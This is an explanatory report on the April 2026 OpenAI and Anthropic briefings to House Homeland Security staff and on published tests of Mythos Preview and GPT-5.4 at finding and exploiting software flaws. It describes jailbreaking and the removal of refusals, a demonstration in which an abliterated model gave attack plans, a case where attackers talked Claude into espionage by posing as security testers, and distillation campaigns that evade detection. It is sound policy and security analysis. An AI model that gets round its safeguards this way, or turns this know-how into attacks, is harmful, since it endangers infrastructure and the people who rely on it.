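# The April 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic briefings to House staff on AI cyber threats

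## What is known about the briefings

On Thursday 23 April 2026, the AI companies OpenAI and Anthropic gave separate classified briefings to staff of the US House Homeland Security Committee. Both briefings covered the companies' newest models, which can find software flaws and work out how to exploit them, and what that ability might mean for critical infrastructure such as water systems and power grids. Axios made the briefings public five days later in *OpenAI, Anthropic meet with House committee over advanced cyber models*, a short news item based on one unnamed committee aide and statements from the companies and the committee's chair.

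Two product announcements led to the briefings. On 7 April Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, a model it considered too good at hacking for general release and gave only to selected organizations. OpenAI followed the next week with GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version of GPT-5.4 tuned for security work that refuses fewer requests. The company offers it to users it has vetted. The United States had no federal framework for regulating AI at the time. In *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary* (2026), given the day before the briefings, Helen Toner said that companies decide whether, when and in what form to share information about how fast AI is advancing. Toner runs a Georgetown University research center on technology and security, and sat on OpenAI's board until 2023.

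### From a flaw to an attack

A vulnerability is a flaw in software that could let someone make it do something it should not. Suppose a town's water utility lets customers read their bills on its website, and the web address of each bill ends in the customer's account number. If the site does not check who is asking, anyone who changes the last digits can see another customer's bill. The flaw may do no harm for years. An exploit is working code or input that uses a vulnerability to cause unauthorized behavior. In this case, it could be a short script that tries every possible account number and collects the name, address and payment history of everyone in town overnight.

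The flaw in the billing software is a zero-day as long as the software's makers don't know about it, and no fix exists. When they find out, they write a patch, a change to the software that closes the hole, and send it to every utility that bought the product. Some utilities install it the same night. Others take months because the one person who looks after the computers is busy or the last update broke something. For them, the flaw has become an N-day, a vulnerability that the maker has disclosed and fixed but that some devices still have. N-days are often easier to attack than zero-days because anyone can study the patch to see where the hole was.

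Using the same sequence against the software that controls pumps and valves would be much worse than leaking water bills, and small utilities tend to patch slowly. Until recently, each step needed a person who could read code closely, guess where it would fail and write a program to prove it. Language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, can now do much of that work. Defenders hope to use them to find and patch flaws first, but fear that attackers will use them too.

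A model's behavior depends on its weights, or parameters, a very large set of numbers that the developer produces through training. Customers of OpenAI and Anthropic send requests over the internet and never receive the weights, but anyone can download, run and alter the weights of an open-weight model. Developers usually train their models to refuse dangerous requests. Jailbreaking means getting a model to give answers that its safeguards are meant to block, for instance by phrasing the question in dense academic prose. Someone who has the weights can disable the refusals altogether.

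Distillation is training one model on the outputs of a stronger one. It is an ordinary technique, and Toner noted that Google distills its larger Gemini models into the smaller, cheaper Flash series. Disputes arise when a company distills a competitor's model in violation of the competitor's terms of service.

### What Axios reported

The committee aide told Axios that the companies had briefed staffers in two separate classified sessions. The aide called the sessions "proactive engagement" on recent model developments and their implications for the cybersecurity of critical infrastructure. The sessions also touched on a White House memo about Chinese copying of American models. OpenAI said it had met several House and Senate committees that week and had also briefed the White House. An Anthropic spokesperson described its session as part of the company's routine updates to congressional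 staff on what its models can do and what this means for national security. Andrew Garbarino, the New York Republican who chairs the committee, gave a general statement about partnership between industry and government.

Little else about the briefings is public. Both companies confirmed that they had briefed the committee's staff, so there is little reason to doubt that the sessions took place. The list of subjects comes only from the aide, as does the word "classified" in Axios's report. Axios did not name the presenters or say how many staffers attended, whether they worked for Democrats as well as Republicans, or whether anyone demonstrated a model. Later coverage has not supplied these details. At a subcommittee hearing on 4 June, the presiding chair mentioned that the committee had held "round tables, hearings and briefings" with the leading AI laboratories, according to the transcript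 at Tech Policy Press. This is consistent with the aide's account but adds no detail.

Axios's original report indicates that there were two meetings and that the audience was committee staff, although it introduced the sessions as among the first such briefings that "lawmakers have had". Three weeks later, CyberScoop's *Closed briefing sets stage for House hearing on Anthropic's Mythos* mentioned "another recent closed briefing with Anthropic and OpenAI" for the committee, almost certainly meaning the April sessions. That phrase suggests that elected members heard both companies at one meeting.

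Members had their own session with Anthropic on 13 May, at which Anthropic staff demonstrated Mythos Preview live. An aide who attended told Government Executive (*House Homeland panel gets a rare look at advanced AI tool*, 2026) that this was one of the first live demonstrations given to Congress, which makes it less likely, though not impossible, that staffers saw one in April. CyberScoop also reported that committee Democrats were still asking for a classified briefing from Anthropic in May. They may have wanted for themselves what staff had already received, or their own staff may not have attended in April, but no public information shows which.

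### Briefings, hearings and secrecy

House rules give the committee responsibility for overall homeland security policy and the work of the Department of Homeland Security, including cybersecurity, according to the Office of the Whistleblower Ombuds' *House Committee on Homeland Security*. The committee does not regulate AI companies. The department includes the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the lead civilian agency for protecting critical infrastructure. If attackers got hold of tools like Mythos Preview, CISA would warn water utilities and help them patch their systems, and the committee would ask whether CISA had enough staff and money to do so. The aide's emphasis on infrastructure is consistent with these responsibilities.

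The Congressional Research Service describes congressional oversight as ranging from investigations by special committees to informal communications by staff. Hearings are near the formal end of that range. Two subcommittees of the House Homeland Security Committee held one on AI and cybersecurity on 17 December 2025. The committee's official transcript, *The Quantum, AI, and Cloud Landscape* (2026), lists the members present and records that four witnesses took an oath. It also includes their prepared statements and the written questions a member sent them afterwards. Because the transcript is public, anyone can look up what Anthropic's witness told Congress and hold the company to it.

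A staff briefing normally leaves no public record. Staff question the presenters freely, and any notes stay in the office. This privacy is useful because a company that has just found a zero-day in widely used software cannot describe it in an open hearing without revealing it to attackers before a patch exists. Logan Graham leads the Anthropic team that tests the company's own models for dangerous abilities. In December he asked the subcommittees for "good and quick and sensitive channels" through which companies could tell the government about new AI threats, according to Axios' *Congress wakes up to AI cyber threat* (2025). A closed session with staff who hold security clearances could be one such channel.

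Because the briefings were classified, outsiders cannot check the account of them. They cannot tell whether the companies gave staff the same picture of their models that they gave the public, or a more alarming or more modest one. They also cannot tell whether staff saw evidence or only heard assertions, or whether anyone challenged the companies' claims. The classification is weak evidence about the content, because people often discuss unclassified matters in classified settings, and the secrecy may have protected government information about China rather than anything the companies had discovered.

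The briefers' interests also affect how much weight the briefings deserve. Both companies were working with federal agencies to give them access to the new models. Anthropic was also in court against the government, after the Pentagon declared the company a "supply chain risk" in a dispute over safeguards on military use of its models. A company in that position has reason to stress that its model would be dangerous in the wrong hands and valuable in the government's. This does not mean that anyone misled the staff, but it does make the fact of a classified briefing weak evidence of how serious the threat is. The tests of these models published by the companies and several outside bodies are better evidence.

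### The same week in Washington

Several other meetings from these weeks are easy to mistake for the briefings of 23 April.

| Date (2026) | Who presented | Audience | Live demonstration |
|---|---|---|---|
| 21 April | OpenAI | About 50 federal cyber defense staff | Yes, of GPT-5.4-Cyber |
| 22 April | NCITE researchers | House members and staff | Yes, of models without safeguards |
| 23 April | OpenAI | House Homeland Security Committee staff | Not public |
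| 23 April | Anthropic | House Homeland Security Committee staff | Not public |
| 13 May | Anthropic | House Homeland Security Committee members | Yes, of Mythos Preview |

OpenAI's event on the Tuesday was partly intended to win customers. According to Axios' *OpenAI briefs feds and Five Eyes on new cyber product* (2026), most of the guests handled everyday cyber defense in their agencies, and agencies that wanted the model had to pass the same vetting as commercial customers. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, argued there that the company's approach to release would let organizations such as local water utilities use advanced tools. The company was also courting state governments and starting to approach the other members of Five Eyes, the intelligence partnership of the United States, Australia, Britain, Canada and New Zealand. Reuters relayed the Axios story the same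 day but said it could not independently verify it. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had met the White House chief of staff and the Treasury secretary on 17 April, according to Axios' *Bessent and Wiles met Anthropic's Amodei in sign of thaw* (2026). The committee's staff were therefore one audience among many, and OpenAI was not exaggerating when it referred to "several" briefings.

At a separate session on Wednesday 22 April, researchers showed House members what an AI model does once its safeguards are removed. The researchers came from the National Counterterrorism Innovation, Technology, and Education Center (NCITE), which is based at the University of Nebraska at Omaha and backed by the Department of Homeland Security. The House Homeland Security Committee republished Politico's account as *House Lawmakers Get a Chilling Demo of 'Jailbroken' AI* (2026). In NCITE's research,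 users had asked two models for a plan to attack the celebrations of the country's 250th anniversary in Washington and hurt as many people as possible. The first model, which had ordinary safeguards, refused. The second had been "abliterated", meaning that someone had deactivated its refusal mechanism, and it gave step-by-step instructions.

Members could then try such models themselves. Battafarano, NCITE's communications manager, wrote in *NCITE Leads Congressional Workshop on "Jailbroken" AI Risks* that members of Congress and the center's students entered the prompts. Garbarino asked one model how to kidnap a member of Congress and told reporters that it answered in less than three seconds.

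This is good evidence that models that will answer such questions exist and are easy to obtain. It is less clear how much the answers would help a real attacker. The presenters concealed the models' names, and neither published account mentions anyone checking the answers for accuracy or comparing them with ordinary web search results. The word "jailbroken" is also imprecise here, because jailbreaking usually means tricking a model that still has its safeguards, whereas abliteration changes the model itself and so requires a copy of the weights.

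The demonstration also had little to do with what OpenAI and Anthropic came to discuss the next day. Lawmakers who attended said it focused mainly on bombings and shootings, and it used models that are easy to obtain, while Mythos Preview remained under Anthropic's control. Axios covered both events in one article. Representative August Pfluger's remark that what he had seen was "very scary" referred to NCITE's demonstration, but it appears a few lines below the account of the company briefings and could be mistaken for a comment on Mythos Preview.

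The aide named the White House memo, released the same day, as a topic of the company briefings. Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, sent the memo, numbered NSTM-4, to the heads of federal agencies. In it, he accused foreign entities, mostly based in China, of "deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns" to distill American models. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* explained that the operators of such a campaign query a closed model millions of times and build a dataset from the replies. They spread the traffic over many proxy accounts to avoid the provider's notice, and they use jailbreaks to get at what the model would normally withhold.

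According to Digital Policy Alert's *White House Office of Science and Technology Policy issued memorandum* (2026), Kratsios promised that the government would tell AI companies what it knew about the campaigns, make it easier for them to coordinate their defenses, and develop best practices with industry. It would also "explore" ways to hold the foreign actors accountable, which does not commit it to acting against them. Even a supporter of sanctions, writing in Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence*, acknowledged that the April measures did not yet impose any penalties.

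Kratsios's memo named no companies, according to Defense One's *China has 'deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns' to steal US AI models* (2026). The most detailed public evidence for its claims came from Anthropic, which in February had accused three Chinese firms, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to have some 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. OpenAI had made a similar complaint about DeepSeek to a House committee that month. A Chinese embassy spokesman responded to the memo by objecting to "unjustified suppression" of Chinese companies, according to *Trump administration vows crackdown on Chinese firms 'exploiting' U.S. AI models* (2026), an Associated Press story published by Michigan Public.

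Toner thought there was strong evidence that Chinese companies distill American models, but less clear evidence of how much this helps them. She thought it unlikely to be the main reason they keep up. Distillation supplies training data that lets a rival shorten or skip some stages of building its own model, but it cannot copy a model whole. Kratsios also conceded in the memo that the copies do not match the full performance of the originals. Illicit distillation is also hard to detect. Kyle Chan, who studies Chinese technology at the Brookings Institution, told the Associated Press that picking it out among all the legitimate requests would be like looking for needles in a haystack.

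Nobody has said why the memo came up in a briefing about hacking, or whether the companies or the staff raised it. The most likely reason is concern that a distilled copy could inherit some of a model's hacking skills without its safeguards. Kratsios warned that distillation can be a way to remove security protections. Representative Bill Huizenga, who sponsored a bill against the practice that the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the same week, cited the cyber capabilities of American models as a reason to act. But the campaigns that Anthropic and OpenAI had described publicly took place in February or earlier, before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. They are evidence that firms were distilling American models, but not that anyone had obtained the new models' hacking skills that way. If the companies gave the staff newer evidence on 23 April, it has not been made public.

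### Earlier contact with Congress

Axios called the sessions "one of the first" briefings that lawmakers had had with the big AI companies about the cyber threats posed by their new models. That description is accurate if "new models" means Mythos Preview and GPT-5.4-Cyber. Anthropic had announced Mythos Preview only sixteen days before the sessions, and GPT-5.4-Cyber was even newer. Their exact place in the order is unclear, because OpenAI held other meetings on Capitol Hill that week and Anthropic regularly briefs staff. The executive branch had heard earlier. The Miami Herald reported that Anthropic briefed senior officials across the government on Mythos Preview's offensive and defensive capabilities before it let any outside organization use the model.

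The phrase is wrong if it is read more broadly to mean that Congress was only now hearing from these companies about AI and hacking. In November 2025 Anthropic disclosed that a group it linked to the Chinese state had used Claude in an espionage campaign. On 26 November the committee's Republican leaders sent letters requesting testimony from Anthropic, Google and the security firm Quantum Xchange (House Homeland Security Committee, *Homeland Republicans Request Anthropic, Google, Quantum Xchange Testimony*, 2025). They wanted Amodei to appear in person, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO called to testify on Chinese AI cyberattack* (2025). Tarun Chhabra, Anthropic's head of national security, appeared before a Senate subcommittee on 2 December to discuss competition with China (Chhabra, *Countering China's Challenge to American AI Leadership*, 2025).

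Graham testified under oath for Anthropic at the House hearing on 17 December. Graham estimated that Claude had automated 80 to 90 percent of the work that human hackers would previously have done in the campaign, and explained that the attackers had persuaded the model it was carrying out legitimate security tests, which is a jailbreak in the strict sense. Members of the two subcommittees therefore had Anthropic's account of AI-assisted hacking four months before the staff briefings.

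Members at the December hearing were candid about how little they felt able to do with what they heard. Josh Brecheen, the Oklahoma Republican who chairs the oversight subcommittee, called the hearing "an exploratory exercise" for members who are not experts. Andy Ogles of Tennessee, who chairs the cybersecurity subcommittee, suggested a working group with industry. By April, Garbarino was holding private roundtables with technology executives, and a House Oversight subcommittee had held one of its own, where members' questions ranged from AI-generated pornography to the war with Iran, according to an article on the website of the Office of Rep. Dave Min. The new information available to staff on 23 April was about the models themselves, since neither Mythos Preview nor GPT-5.4-Cyber had been announced when Graham testified in December.

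## What the companies' own tests found

OpenAI and Anthropic had both published test results for their new models before they briefed the committee's staff on 23 April. Those results are the closest public guide to what the presenters could have shown. Anthropic had released a long technical study of Mythos Preview and a system card, in which a developer describes a model's abilities and risks. OpenAI had released a system card for GPT-5.4 and a short announcement of GPT-5.4-Cyber.

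Anthropic's results are strong evidence that Mythos Preview turns vulnerabilities into working exploits far more often than earlier models did, but much weaker evidence about how it would perform against an actively defended network. OpenAI's results describe a capable model, but they include no test of GPT-5.4-Cyber itself.

### How Anthropic searched for vulnerabilities

In *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) put a program and its source code in a container isolated from the internet and other systems. They started Mythos Preview inside it with a one-paragraph prompt that amounted to "Please find a security vulnerability in this program." The model then worked alone. It typically read the code, guessed where a flaw might be and ran the program to test the guess. It finished by reporting either that it had found nothing or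 that it had found a bug, with a demonstration.

The team ran many copies of the model at once and assigned each a different file so that they wouldn't all find the same bug. The model had first rated each file from 1 to 5 by how likely it was to contain something interesting. A file that only defines a few constants would get a 1, and a file that handles data from the internet might get a 5. The copies started with the highest-rated files and worked down. Another copy then read each bug report and judged whether the problem was real and worth attention. Human contractors checked the most severe findings before Anthropic sent them to the software's maintainers.

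The researchers concentrated on zero-days partly because a model may have read about any older flaw during training. When they asked Mythos Preview to exploit some known Linux vulnerabilities, it sometimes referred to published walkthroughs. Zero-days have no published walkthroughs, so a model can't find them by recalling its training data.

They also concentrated on memory errors, in which a program reads or writes memory it shouldn't. A standard tool can confirm these errors automatically, so false alarms are rare. The results are less informative about flaws like the one in the water utility's billing site, where the software runs exactly as written. No tool reliably flags that kind of flaw. Carlini and colleagues reported finding many such flaws, including ways to log in without a password, but they gave no specifics because maintainers had not yet patched any.

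### The OpenBSD flaw

The first example in the study is a 27-year-old vulnerability in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security and often used in firewalls and routers. When computers exchange data over the internet, they number each piece so that the receiver can report which pieces have arrived. OpenBSD keeps a list of the missing pieces, and Mythos Preview found two mistakes in the code that updates this list.

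One mistake was a missing check that did no harm by itself. The other could make the system write to memory that wasn't there, but only if a single number was both below one value and above a larger one. No number can ordinarily be both, but the counters involved wrap around when they run out of digits, like a car's odometer, and the comparison gives wrong answers for numbers that are extremely far apart. The missing check let such numbers through. A reviewer who saw either mistake alone could reasonably have thought it safe, which is probably why both survived for so long.

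An attacker could have used the flaw to crash OpenBSD machines remotely and repeatedly. Crashing a company's firewall this way could cut the company off from the internet. The flaw would not have let the attacker read files or run commands. Anthropic says the maintainers have since patched it.

The run that found the flaw cost under $50, but Carlini and colleagues warn that this number makes sense only in hindsight. They made about a thousand runs on OpenBSD for a total of just under $20,000, and nobody could have known in advance which one would succeed. The other runs turned up several dozen more findings, so the total shouldn't be attributed to this flaw alone. If all of those were worth having, each cost several hundred dollars. That is still cheap for a government or a criminal group, but it is several times the $50 figure.

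### From vulnerability to exploit

Mythos Preview stood out for its ability to exploit flaws rather than find them. In March, Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues (2026) reported in *Partnering with Mozilla to improve Firefox’s security* that Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic's next-best model, found 22 vulnerabilities in the Firefox browser in two weeks. However, it produced only two working exploits in several hundred attempts. Carlini and colleagues repeated the experiment with Mythos Preview and got 181 working exploits, plus 29 attempts that gained partial control.

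For those attempts, according to the system card, Anthropic gave the model crashes that Opus 4.6 had found in Firefox, sorted into 50 categories, and let it try each category five times, for 250 tries in all. To succeed, the model had to run its own code and copy a secret file. It attacked the part of Firefox that runs code in web pages, without the sandbox that normally confines it or the browser's other outer defenses. None of the 181 exploits would have worked on an ordinary Firefox user without another exploit to escape the sandbox.

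Almost all the successes also relied on the same two bugs, which the model kept choosing even when it started from a different category. When Anthropic reran the test without them, the success rate fell from 72.4 to 4.4 percent, according to flyingpenguin's *The Boy That Cried Mythos*, a hostile reading of the system card. An attacker needs only one working exploit, and Opus 4.6 could rarely exploit the same two bugs, so that reading goes too far in treating the drop as fatal to the claim. Still, the figure of 181 counts successful attempts, not different exploits. Mythos Preview used four distinct bugs across the two versions of the test, while Opus 4.6 used one unreliably.

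A broader internal test used about a thousand projects from OSS-Fuzz, a service that feeds open-source programs random input and watches for crashes. The researchers gave each model one run at each of roughly 7,000 entry points, the places where a program takes in data. They graded the worst crash on a five-step scale, from a simple crash to complete control of the program. Opus 4.6 and a smaller model, Sonnet 4.6, each reached the third step once and got no further. Mythos Preview reached the top step on ten separate targets, all fully patched against known flaws. That is a low success rate, but these programs are among the most heavily tested in the world.

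The worst flaw that Carlini and colleagues could describe in full was in FreeBSD, another operating system. The 17-year-old flaw let anyone on the internet take complete control of a server running a common file-sharing service. Mythos Preview found it and wrote the exploit within several hours, without human help after the first prompt. It succeeded partly because the protections that normally stop this type of attack happened not to cover that piece of code. An outside company had also shown that Opus 4.6 could exploit the same flaw with a person guiding it, so the advance was that Mythos Preview did it without that guidance.

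Mythos Preview did worse against Linux, which runs most of the world's servers. It found many flaws that an attacker could trigger remotely, but after several thousand scans it had not exploited any of them, because Linux has several layers of defense. It did better at privilege escalation, in which someone with an ordinary account on a machine takes full control of it. In nearly a dozen cases it did this by linking two to four vulnerabilities. It failed to produce a working exploit for a flaw in a virtual machine monitor, the software that keeps one cloud customer's programs separate from another's.

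Two of the study's more striking claims need qualification. The study says the researchers built a web page that could take over a visitor's operating system. Mythos Preview found the browser flaws and wrote the first stage alone, but the researchers worked with it to extend the attack. The study also says that Anthropic engineers with no security training asked for an exploit in the evening and had a complete one by morning. It doesn't report how many engineers tried this or how often it failed. Because the engineers worked at an AI company, they probably knew better than most people how to get results out of a model.

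The system card also reports scores on two public benchmarks. Mythos Preview solved all 35 of the Cybench capture-the-flag tasks that Anthropic ran, in which a model breaks into a prepared target and retrieves a hidden string. Anthropic concluded that the test had become too easy to be informative. On CyberGym, in which a model tries to reproduce 1,507 known vulnerabilities from short descriptions, Mythos Preview scored 83 percent, compared with 67 percent for Opus 4.6.

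The results most relevant to the briefings came from outside testers whom Anthropic did not name. They ran an early version of Mythos Preview on cyber ranges, simulated networks in which a model must carry out a multi-step attack. It completed an attack on a corporate network that would take an expert more than ten hours, which no other model had done. Anthropic inferred that the model could attack small, poorly defended company networks without human help. But it could not complete a range that simulated operational technology, the equipment that runs pumps, valves and power lines. It also found no new way out of a properly configured and patched sandbox. Its performance was still improving when it reached the limit on how much text it could process, so a longer attempt might have gone further. Even so, as of April Anthropic had published no test in which Mythos Preview successfully attacked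 industrial equipment.

### Anthropic's follow-up studies

Two studies published after the briefings addressed some of the weaknesses of the April results.

*Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, May 2026) reported results on three benchmarks. Seunghyun Lee and David Brumley of Carnegie Mellon University and the security company Bugcrowd built the first, ExploitBench, from 41 patched vulnerabilities in V8, the part of Google Chrome that runs the code in web pages. A model receives a vulnerable version and the patch, and a program scores how far the model gets, with no human or AI judge. Researchers at four institutions, with contributors from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, built ExploitGym, which covers 898 patched vulnerabilities and gives models two hours for each one. SCONE-bench, which Anthropic helped create, uses a simulation to measure how much money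 a model could steal from smart contracts, which are programs that hold and move funds on a blockchain.

*Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits* (Xiao, Abbott and colleagues, June 2026) tested whether models could exploit N-days, flaws for which a patch already exists. The models were given 18 recent security patches for Firefox and 21 for the Windows kernel, the core of the operating system, and asked to write exploits against unpatched copies. They could read the source code for Firefox, but for Windows they had only the compiled programs and Microsoft's public notices, which is what an attacker would have on the day of the patch.

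| Test (2026) | Targets | Exploited by Mythos Preview | Exploited by comparison models |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench, May | 41 in Chrome's V8 | 21 | 0 for all others on the same setup |
| ExploitGym, May | 898 in open-source programs, V8 and Linux | 157 | 15 (Opus 4.6) |
| SCONE-bench, May | 12 smart contracts | 12 | Fewer than 12 |
| N-days, June | 18 in Firefox | 8 | 2 (Opus 4.8) |
| N-days, June | 21 in the Windows kernel | 8 | 0 (Opus 4.8) |

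In ExploitBench, Mythos Preview succeeded on 21 different bugs, which is the best answer to the complaint that the Firefox result depended on two. The model also had to escape an internal sandbox that confines V8, although full control of V8 still means control of only one browser tab. Anthropic ran the Claude models itself and sent the transcripts to Lee and Brumley, who verified the results.

The vulnerabilities were all public, so memory may have helped Mythos Preview, but Lee described a case where that seems unlikely. Known exploits for one of the bugs worked only some of the time. Lee had discussed a more reliable approach with someone who had written one of them, and that person had dismissed it as too complicated. Mythos Preview carried out that approach with no published example to follow.

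The model still failed most ExploitGym tasks. It succeeded in 157, about 17 percent, with some standard protections switched off. In 69 other tasks, it reached the hidden string through a different vulnerability from the one assigned. The benchmark doesn't count those, but they would still be useful to an attacker. On SCONE-bench, Mythos Preview took a simulated $35 million, $15 million more than the next-best model.

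The June study bears most directly on water utilities and other organizations that patch slowly. Mythos Preview wrote its first Firefox exploit in just under an hour. Mozilla had put the fix for that flaw in its public code 18 days before releasing it in a new version of Firefox, so an attacker watching the code would have had more than two weeks' head start on every user. The eight Windows exploits cost $15,700 in total, or about $2,000 each. Microsoft's update service typically takes seven days to offer a patch to 90 percent of an organization's computers. Xiao and colleagues calculated that the model would have finished all eight exploits before the first of those computers received the update.

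For comparison, the 2017 WannaCry attack came 59 days after Microsoft released the relevant patch. Utilities that relied on having that long to install patches can't count on it if attackers get a model like this one.

Xiao and colleagues did not test the other steps of an attack, which they note include finding targets, delivering the exploit and avoiding detection. The Windows flaws work only for someone who already has an account on the machine, and the Firefox tests again used only the browser's engine for running web code. The comparison models also produced a few Firefox exploits when Anthropic turned off their safeguards, so part of this ability already existed in models that anyone could pay to use.

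### What OpenAI had published

OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (5 March 2026) rates the model "High" for cybersecurity. OpenAI defines a High model as one that removes bottlenecks to scaling cyberattacks, either by automating whole operations against reasonably well-protected targets or by automating the discovery and exploitation of vulnerabilities that matter in practice. The company did not claim to have shown that GPT-5.4 can do this, but the model passed a set of minimum tests, so OpenAI could not rule it out and applied the rating as a precaution. It had done the same for GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it treated as High in this area.

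The rating relied on three tests. One used capture-the-flag tasks of professional difficulty. Another, CVE-Bench, required the model to find and exploit flaws in web applications without seeing their code. The third and most realistic was OpenAI's own cyber range, with 15 scenarios. GPT-5.4 passed 11 of them, one fewer than the older GPT-5.3-Codex. It failed the scenario that required evading software that detects intruders, and another that required getting around a firewall.

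The scoring was generous, because a scenario counted as passed if the model succeeded once in 16 tries, and a real intruder who fails 15 times is likely to attract attention. OpenAI acknowledged that the range has no defenders to interrupt an attack and is less cluttered than a real network. It also said that excelling on all three tests is not enough to show that a model is High.

OpenAI also published results from Irregular, a security company that tests AI models. GPT-5.4 succeeded in 88 percent of attempts at single-step network attacks, 73 percent of attempts at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, and 48 percent of attempts at avoiding detection. On longer operations, it solved five of 11 scenarios at least once, but its average success rate was 11 percent. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-5.4-Thinking Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* concludes that the model would help moderately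 skilled attackers most, and that its skills transfer less well to real operations where staying hidden matters.

GPT-5.4-Cyber followed on 14 April. According to OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026), it refuses fewer requests and can analyze compiled programs, the form in which companies sell most commercial software. This helps defenders, who rarely have the source code of a suspicious program, but it also helps anyone looking for security flaws in a product whose maker keeps the code secret.

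The announcement contains no test results for GPT-5.4-Cyber. The figures for GPT-5.4 are the nearest substitute, but they may understate what the specialized version can do. OpenAI gave government testers in the United States and Britain access to GPT-5.4-Cyber, and by 7 May the company was introducing a successor, according to OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026).

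OpenAI's evidence was therefore much thinner than Anthropic's. None of its published tests had GPT-5.4 find an unknown flaw in a major operating system or browser, or write an exploit for one. Its announcement credits a separate scanning tool, Codex Security, with contributing to fixes for more than 3,000 serious vulnerabilities, but doesn't list them. OpenAI was more open than Anthropic in that it published a pass or fail result for every scenario in its range. If its presenters told the staff on 23 April that GPT-5.4-Cyber was as dangerous as Mythos Preview, nothing the company had published supported that claim.

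### What outsiders can check

Anthropic chose its own tests and decided which successes to describe. It also reported failures, which makes the account more credible, but readers saw the examples that its researchers thought most impressive. Schneier on Security's *Mythos and Cybersecurity* (2026) notes that the security company Aisle replicated many of these examples with smaller, cheaper public models. Aisle's results are a fair reason to doubt that only Mythos Preview could have found these flaws, but they matter less for the claims about exploits. It is also easier to recognize a flaw after someone has announced it than to find it among thousands of files.

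In April the bigger obstacle to checking Anthropic's findings was that the company withheld most of the details, because maintainers had fully patched fewer than 1 percent of the potential vulnerabilities it had found. Readers had to take the claim of "thousands" of serious flaws largely on trust. The main support for it came from Anthropic's contractors, who reviewed 198 of the model's reports and agreed exactly with its severity rating in 89 percent of them. Because the model had written the reports, its ratings may have influenced theirs.

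The agreement rate has held up on a larger sample. On its public dashboard for 2 November, Anthropic (2026) reported 88 percent agreement on 1,868 findings. But the outside firms rated 65 percent of these findings "high", so rating every finding "high" would have produced 65 percent agreement. The firms agreed with only 170 of the 302 ratings of "critical", the top grade, and lowered most of the others to "high". In April Carlini and colleagues projected more than a thousand further critical vulnerabilities. By November the firms had rated 189 of the findings in this comparison "critical", although they still had many more to review.

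Maintainers rated the findings as less severe than Claude did. *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) compared the ratings about five months after the April announcement. Among findings that both had rated, Claude rated 91.5 percent as critical or high, while maintainers rated only 51.3 percent that way. Garrity works for VulnCheck, which sells information about vulnerabilities. Anthropic attributes the difference to project-specific rules that maintainers apply and the model can't see. That may well be true, but those rules often concern whether an attacker could reach the flaw in normal use, which is a large part of what severity should measure.

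Carlini and colleagues published 15 hashes so that outsiders could later check some of the hidden claims. A hash is a short code that a standard formula computes from a document. Nobody can work backward from the code to the document or find a different document that produces the same code. If Anthropic later releases a report that matches a hash from April, readers will know that it had that report in April. Until then, a hash proves very little, because the document could be empty. The researchers promised to replace each hash with a link to the document within 135 days of reporting the flaw. The deadline for anything reported by 7 April was 20 August.

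It is unclear whether Anthropic has kept this promise. The study still displayed the bare hashes in July, before the deadline. The dashboard doesn't mention the April hashes. It has its own list, but Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) explains that those hashes use a longer format and are made from a different type of document.

Some of the flaws seem to have been made public. The dashboard lists one in Firecracker, a virtual machine monitor, that closely matches the unnamed one in the April study. It also lists privilege escalation flaws in FreeBSD and Linux like those the researchers had described. These entries make it more likely that the April claims were accurate, but readers can't confirm the match without the original documents. The dashboard covers only open-source software, so readers can't use it to check claims about closed products, such as a way to bypass a smartphone's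 lock screen.

*Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026) shows that the number of real flaws is large. By 22 May, Anthropic had reported 1,596 vulnerabilities to maintainers, who had patched 97. By 2 November, those totals had risen to 5,087 reported and 629 patched. They include findings by other Claude models, so they don't measure Mythos Preview alone. Outside firms had reviewed 6,376 of nearly 38,000 candidates and confirmed 94 percent as real, a figure that includes duplicates and bugs that maintainers are unlikely to fix. Anthropic sent maintainers more than 3,000 other findings without that review and warns that some may be false alarms.

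The counts have contained errors. Garrity found that the dashboard counted 421 findings as patched when the detailed list showed only 202, and that maintainers had fixed 18 of the published flaws before Anthropic reported them. In November Anthropic lowered three of its totals after discovering that many of the findings it had reported were duplicates.

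## What independent tests found

The AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body that tests advanced models before and after their release, ran most of the detailed public tests done outside the two companies. Its results support Anthropic's main claim. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete a long attack on AISI's simulated company network. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did the same within weeks, and by December newer OpenAI models had broken into a network that AISI had built to be much harder. None of these networks had human defenders.

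### Single puzzles and whole networks

AISI measures hacking ability in two ways. The simpler is a set of about 95 capture-the-flag tasks, each of which tests a particular skill, such as working out what a program does without its source code, breaking weak encryption or exploiting a memory error. The tasks come in four levels of difficulty. According to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the lowest level suits a technical person who knows little about security, such as a data analyst, and the highest usually calls for more than ten years of experience in the field.

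An intruder at a water utility would need to use many of these skills in the right order and recover when something failed. AISI tests for this with cyber ranges. Its best-known range, "The Last Ones", simulates a company with about 20 machines on four connected networks. The model starts inside with no passwords and has to reach a protected database and copy the data. To get there, it must map the network, steal login details and use them to move from one machine to the next. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026), a paper that reuses AISI's data, counts 32 steps in the attack, grouped into nine milestones. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete it.

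The other range, "Cooling Tower", simulates a seven-step attack on an industrial control system. It more closely matches what worried the House committee. The attacker still has to get through ordinary office computers before reaching the industrial equipment.

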